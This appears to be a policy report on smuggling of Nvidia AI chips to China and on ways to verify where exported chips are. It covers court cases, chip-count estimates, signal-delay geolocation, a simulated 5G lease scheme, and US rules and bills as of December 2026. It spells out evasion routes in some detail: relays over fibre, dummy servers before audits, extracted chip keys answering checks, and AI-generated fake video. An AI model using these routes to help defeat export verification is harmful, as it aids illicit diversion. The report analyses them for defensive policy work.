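The local news site Covering Katy reports that Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, in a case involving a Texas man named Hsu. Hsu had already sold $10.8 million worth of chips in late 2024. Those chips went to Singapore in November and then to Hong Kong without a licence, with papers that described them as "Computer Servers". Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect them before they left. Smugglers have a reason to authenticate their goods because their customers do not want fakes either. The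 inspection protected the buyer but did not prevent the export.

ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026) reports Super Micro's statement that its cooperation with the authorities in Taiwan enabled them to seize 50 servers. Someone had obtained these by fraud after the company sold them to an authorised reseller. Separately, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. They allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips reached China. The 50 seized servers could be among the other 56, but the reports do not connect the two cases.

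Some schemes were easier to detect from their documents than others. In a Tampa case, the recorded buyer of chips bound for China was Janford Realtor, a company that prosecutors found had never completed a property deal. Looking up the buyer might have raised suspicion, because an estate agency has no obvious use for AI processors. In a Los Angeles case, the goods were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore and the paperwork appeared valid when they left. Exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time, so a customs officer who checked the papers would have had little reason to object.

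The Department of Justice has described the evidence in the Super Micro case in detail but has not disclosed what started the investigation. The camera footage may have surfaced only after investigators suspected Company-1. None of the accounts of these cases describes a failed test of a chip's identity as the first clue. The reported clues came from a stopped shipment and a manufacturer's cooperation.

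These failures all occurred at the first step after the authorised sale, which has long been a weak point. Gerut recounts that Super Micro itself pleaded guilty in 2006 to exporting computer equipment to Iran, having made six shipments through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003. The Commerce Department tightened control of that step on 16 November 2026, when it announced that advanced chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Officials will then see more buyers before the goods leave, but they will still have to recognise false ones, including any that can produce forged leases and years of orders, as Company-1 allegedly could.

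### How much the known cases add up to

Nvidia plays down how much buyers benefit from smuggled chips. After the arrests, a spokesperson called diversion to China "a losing proposition across the board" (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). The company offers no service or support for diverted systems and considers enforcement "rigorous and effective".

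Lack of support is a real drawback, since a large cluster needs repairs and software updates. But buyers evidently accepted this, and a chip keeps working without a warranty. The claim about enforcement is harder to accept because, if the indictment is accurate, Company-1 bought servers for two years and passed two company audits. Nvidia also has a commercial interest here, since evidence of widespread diversion strengthens the case for tighter limits on its exports.

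The sums in the case can be turned into a rough number of chips. At the price given in the draft treaty, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, each H100 costs $31,250:

$2.5 billion ÷ $31,250 = 80,000 H100s

$510 million ÷ $31,250 ≈ 16,300 H100s

These figures are approximate because some of the servers held newer chips with a different price and speed, and because prosecutors have not said that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. If all the servers went there, this customer would account for about an eighth of that total.

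Smuggling does look small compared with the world's stock, since Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 3% of its world total for the same date. A company that sells millions of chips may find diversion on that scale tolerable, and most of its customers are clearly not smugglers.

A treaty would have much less room for error. If someone ran the servers that allegedly left in those few weeks of 2025 together, at the efficiency the draft assumes, they would reach the 10²⁴-operation threshold of its training ban in about 17 hours. Prosecutors' cases give only a lower limit on what has gone missing, because they cover only the schemes that investigators discovered. The dummies in Company-1's warehouses were meant to hide the absence of $2.5 billion worth of servers.

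## Checking where genuine chips are

Exposing the dummies in Company-1's warehouses would not have shown where the real servers were. Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways to check whether exported chips are still at their permitted site. They think each method could start within about a year.

| Check | What the checker sees | What a good result shows | Main cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
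| Export papers | Licences, invoices, tracking data and warehouse receipts for a sample of chips | The papers agree that the chips reached the licensed buyer | Staff time, which software could reduce | Low |
| Site visit | The machines, their serial numbers and the owner's stock list | The sampled chips were in the building that day | Travel, trained inspectors and access to private premises | High |
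| Fixed video cameras | Live pictures of the server rooms | Machines with the right labels are there, if the pictures are real | Secure cameras and their installation | Medium |
| Guided video tour | Pictures from a camera that staff carry where the auditor directs | The same, at the time of the tour | Staff time on both sides | Medium |
| Return request | The chip itself, at an embassy or similar office | The owner can produce that chip within a day or two | Shipping, secure storage and trained embassy staff | High |
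| Signal delay | The time a chip takes to answer a distant server | The chip is within a certain distance of the server | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | High |

A high rating means that a state-backed buyer, a front company or a professional smuggler would find the check hard to evade. A moderately resourced opponent could defeat a low-rated check alone. The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

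### Papers, visits and video

Many chips pass through a large distributor and then one of many small resellers around the world. Following every chip to its user would require the cooperation of foreign companies and governments. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use export papers mainly to confirm that American firms do not sell directly to forbidden customers, though forged papers can defeat even this check.

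A site visit is much more useful if inspectors know what should be there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls, has records of how many chips a customer has received, but not of how many are on site now. Some foreign data centres with a special authorisation must already keep stock lists and report twice a year, and BIS could extend that requirement to others. Without a list, a visit can still reveal a large diversion, for instance if the building is too small to hold the chips the customer bought.

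Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check their escorts' names against a list submitted in advance, look for tampered labels and verify a running chip's identity cryptographically. Their high rating seems to assume a visit like this, which is stricter than the one where "Michael" allegedly answered the questions. BIS has too few staff to make such visits routine. Accredited private auditors could carry out some of them, but no accreditation scheme exists yet.

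Auditors can inspect a data centre by video instead of travelling to it. UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to monitor missile-engine test stands, and the IAEA uses cameras to monitor nuclear material. However, an owner could now replace the live video with video that AI generates in real time. To make this harder, each fixed camera can sign its footage with a key stored in its hardware and be placed in view of another camera. When staff guide an auditor through the site by video, the auditor can ask them to hold up a code or open a particular rack. These precautions help to show that the video is live, but a room full of well-labelled dummies might look as convincing on a screen as a real data centre.

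### Asking for a chip back

In a return request, an auditor randomly selects serial numbers from a register and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the matching chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there examine the chips and send them back. This also works for chips in storage, which cannot respond to a signal.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres replace chips anyway. Staff at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year, a rate that would mean 45 chips a year in a fleet of 10,000. By the sampling formula for nuclear inspections, inspectors need to check 59 chips for a 95% chance of detecting a 5% loss. Requesting that many each year would more than double the number of chips a fleet of 10,000 has to swap. For a fleet of 100,000, which would replace about 450 a year anyway, the extra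 work would be minor.

The deadline is also less strict than it looks. If 5% of the chips are missing, a sample of 59 will contain about three of them. A flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes roughly four hours, so a smuggler who knew where those three were could bring them back in a suitcase in time. Avellar and Grunewald want owners to use an established courier, which would help if the courier collected the chips at the data centre. Otherwise the smuggler could hand them to the courier after landing.

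### How the delay calculation works

Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be close. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures the time until the reply arrives. Because the signal travels there and back, the greatest possible distance is:

distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a reply within 1 millisecond, using the speed of light in a vacuum:

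300,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 150 km

Light travels about a third more slowly in the glass of an optical fibre:

200,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 100 km

The safe figure for an inspector is 150 km, because an owner might use a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip is usually closer than either distance because cables bend and computers take time to respond.

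A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. If a reply takes 26 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Singapore, the chip could be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a signal would need that long for the round trip by direct fibre. The chip could also be next door on a congested network. Owners can add delay deliberately, although they cannot shorten the time that light needs for the journey. A sensible rule therefore requires a fast reply to a landmark near the permitted site and treats a slow one as a failure to confirm the location.

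The time limit has to be short. If the Singapore landmark accepts replies within 30 milliseconds, to allow for ordinary internet traffic, a smuggler in Shenzhen with a direct private cable can pass. A limit of 5 milliseconds would exclude Shenzhen, because a chip that meets it can be at most 750 km away. Near a border, even 1 millisecond may be too long. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so that limit would not let a landmark there exclude a chip just across the border. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

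The reply must also come from the right chip, or an owner could leave a cheap computer near the landmark to answer in the chip's place. The landmark therefore sends a fresh challenge for the chip to sign, as in an anti-counterfeiting test. If the cheap computer forwards the challenge to the real chip in Shenzhen, the reply is valid but arrives too late. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because the cheap computer can then sign the challenge itself, without the delay. It also fails if someone takes over the landmark and records false times.

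Recent Nvidia chips already contain such keys. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the check has worked on H100s, and that Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

### A radio inside the chip's package

Ordinary networks make honest replies irregular, which forces the verifier to allow extra time. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose to reduce this variation by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the AI processor. The chip would then answer without going through the owner's computers. Each approved site would have its own 5G cell, run by a licensed phone company and set up for short, regular delays. A check would go as follows:

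1. At a random moment, the verifier sends the chip a new message through the cell.
2. The chip returns an encrypted reply containing its identity, a message number and the identity of the cell it is using.
3. The verifier checks that the reply is authentic, that the number is current, that the phone company's records show the same cell, and that the reply arrived in time.
4. If everything is in order, the verifier sends a signed "lease", which permits the chip to compute until a stated time.
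5. If the lease runs out before the chip passes another check, the chip stops. It resumes after the next successful one.

A cheat could keep the chip elsewhere and relay its messages by fibre to the approved cell. How far away it could be depends on the gap between the verifier's time limit and the fastest honest reply. In the simulations that gap was 2.60 milliseconds:

200,000 km/s × 0.0026 s ÷ 2 = 260 km

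With ordinary 5G, the gap was 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of 3,928 km. A phone on an ordinary cell may wait up to 10 milliseconds for its turn to transmit, and that wait can mask the extra delay of a relayed message.

Rajaraman and colleagues simulated 20 cells with 1,000 checks each. Their system rejected 27% of replies sent through a 150 km relay, 99% at 250 km and all of them at 300 km or more. The verifier also flags any chip that fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks, and this rule caught all 20 chips behind a shorter, 100 km relay.

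The leases address a weakness in an earlier design, which permanently disabled a chip after one failed check. The time limit rejects about one honest reply in a thousand, so the earlier design would have permanently disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips. With leases, no honest chip stopped for longer than one round.

Rajaraman and colleagues have not built the hardware. They simulated a single chip 300 metres from its base station, with a clear line of sight and no other traffic. In a large data centre, thousands of chips would share the cells. The simulator also lacked two features that should speed up replies, so they do not claim that a real cell would do better or worse. They did not simulate the comparison with the phone company's records.

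The design also assumes that nobody can tamper with the package and that the phone company is independent of the chip's owner. The second assumption is reasonable for a private data centre in Malaysia, but under a treaty the inspected state might control the phone company, which would make the company's records unreliable.

### What a missing reply means

A chip cannot respond to a location check if it is switched off, in storage, offline or broken. It also sends no response between the factory and the data centre, which Avellar and Grunewald identify as a blind spot. Servers that a smuggler repacks and sends on, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, may never run at the permitted site. A rule could narrow this gap by setting a deadline for every delivered chip's first response.

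After that, the rule has to say how much silence is acceptable. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, inspectors check each one daily, and an honest chip misses one check in a thousand. About ten chips will be silent on an average day, too many for a visit each time. If inspectors wait for three misses in a row, and the misses are independent, the expected number of false alarms a day is:

10,000 × 0.001³ = 0.00001

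That is one in about 270 years if misses are independent, but real misses are not, because a power cut stops every chip in a building from responding. Owners would need a way to report outages, and inspectors would need a cheap way to check those reports, such as a video tour. Inspectors could check chips in storage by visiting or by requesting their return.

How long chips can be allowed to go without reporting depends on what the missing chips could do together. By the draft treaty's figures, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned amount of training in 12 days, so a two-week grace period would be too long for them, though it would hardly matter for a group of 16. Inspectors would also have to add up the missing chips across sites, since an owner could take ten from each of 100 buildings.

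Under a lease, a chip that stops responding soon stops computing, so the owner bears the consequences of a missing response. But a fault in the verifier's servers could also halt data centres that follow the rules.

### Practice and law in December 2026

Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool was optional at first, but that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require it at "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, and that it covers more than 100,000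 GPUs. That is well under 1% of the world's stock.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that customers can disable or remove the tool's software because it runs on their own machines. Nvidia has leverage over neoclouds because they usually want more chips. It has reportedly used this leverage in Southeast Asia, where cloud companies must join a monitoring programme to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But the threat of losing future supplies means little to a smuggler who buys through front companies.

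Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach the act and two related bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed that package by 5 December.

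The act would not necessarily lead to signal-based tracking. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department could choose location signals or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for the inspectors. The objection is sound, since cameras allegedly recorded Sun relabelling dummies the day before an inspection.

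The Commerce Department has meanwhile tightened its licensing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule that extended export licensing to Malaysia and four other countries took effect on 19 November 2026. It also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, gives the threshold as 12 million points of processing performance and says that data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027. If these are the points used in US export rules, an H100 counts for about 15,800:

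12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At the efficiency that the draft treaty assumes, 760 H100s would reach its training ban in about 15 days.

BIS (2026) says the aim is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A location check cannot detect this, because the chips stay in their permitted building while a forbidden customer uses them from abroad. To find such a customer, an auditor would have to examine the data centre's records of who used which chips and who paid.

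### Arguments for and against location checks

Supporters want investigators to learn of a diversion while it is happening. In the smuggling cases that Rajaraman and colleagues describe, investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Faisal, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show which country it goes to.

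Some companies also expect commercial benefits. *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cites NBC, describes a letter to Congress in which GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis argued that reliable checks would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales. All three companies develop location technology, and they acknowledge in the letter that they would profit.

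The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could track chips. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Still, the H100 prototype and Fleet Intelligence make it hard to call a basic check infeasible. "Untested" is fairer, since no published trial has tested the method against a determined smuggler.

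The association also fears that American companies would lose exports under the act. A foreign buyer may prefer a chip that does not report to Washington, if a good one is available. Beijing has attacked the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It objects to the whole group, which includes limits on chip sales and chipmaking equipment, and it has an obvious interest in keeping its companies supplied.

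The main security worry is that an attacker could misuse the mechanism. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any and argued publicly that built-in kill switches would help hackers. The danger depends on the design. A chip that only signs a random number gives an attacker little to use, although the new software could contain flaws. If the chip needs a lease to run, an attacker could keep hidden chips working by stealing the verifier's signing key, or stop legitimately held chips by blocking the verifier's messages.

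The checks also differ in how much private information they expose. A signal check needs to reveal only a chip's identity, its rough location and when it is online, not what it is computing. For a whole fleet, however, these details would show how many chips a company has at each site and when it expands. A government might worry that an enemy could use the same list to choose missile targets. An independent verifier could reduce the exposure by reporting only whether each chip passed. Fleet Intelligence also collects data from the servers, so its users have to trust Nvidia with more information.

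### Smugglers, states and chips already sold

A smuggler can forge papers, reroute traffic or keep a chip offline, but probably cannot extract the key from a modern chip. A state with its own chip engineers may be able to. It could then run the chip somewhere else and leave a small device at the declared site that uses the key to answer location checks on time. If every chip has a different key, hiding 1,000 chips this way would take 1,000 extractions. A visiting inspector could expose the device with the same timed calculation that exposes a decoy.

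Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for signal delay therefore looks generous against such a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips don't need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in IAEA verification. That standard suits chips at declared sites but not hidden chips.

A state also controls the cables on its territory. If the other side keeps its landmark server in its embassy there, the host can slow messages in the cable outside the embassy, but it cannot make a distant chip answer sooner. The host could make all its chips look unconfirmed and blame the network, but inspectors would have to treat this like any other unexplained failure to respond.

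New chips can be built with location features, but the more ambitious features will take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop counters that record how much a chip has computed, and another four years for chips with these counters to become widespread. A built-in 5G radio would take similarly long, because nobody can add one to a finished chip.

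A software update could add the delay check to some chips already in use, such as H100s. Honest owners might install it if their next order depended on it, but smugglers would not. The Chip Security Act would apply to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it would not cover chips inside the United States and might not cover chips that stay with their current foreign owners. A treaty would have to cover both groups.

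The update could still help investigators find older chips indirectly. Once most lawfully held chips respond, the makers can compare their serial numbers with those of all the chips they have sold. The chips that don't respond would include some smuggled years ago, along with broken ones that nobody recorded as scrap. Investigators could trace each missing chip to its last known buyer, though some of those buyers will have been front companies that no longer exist.
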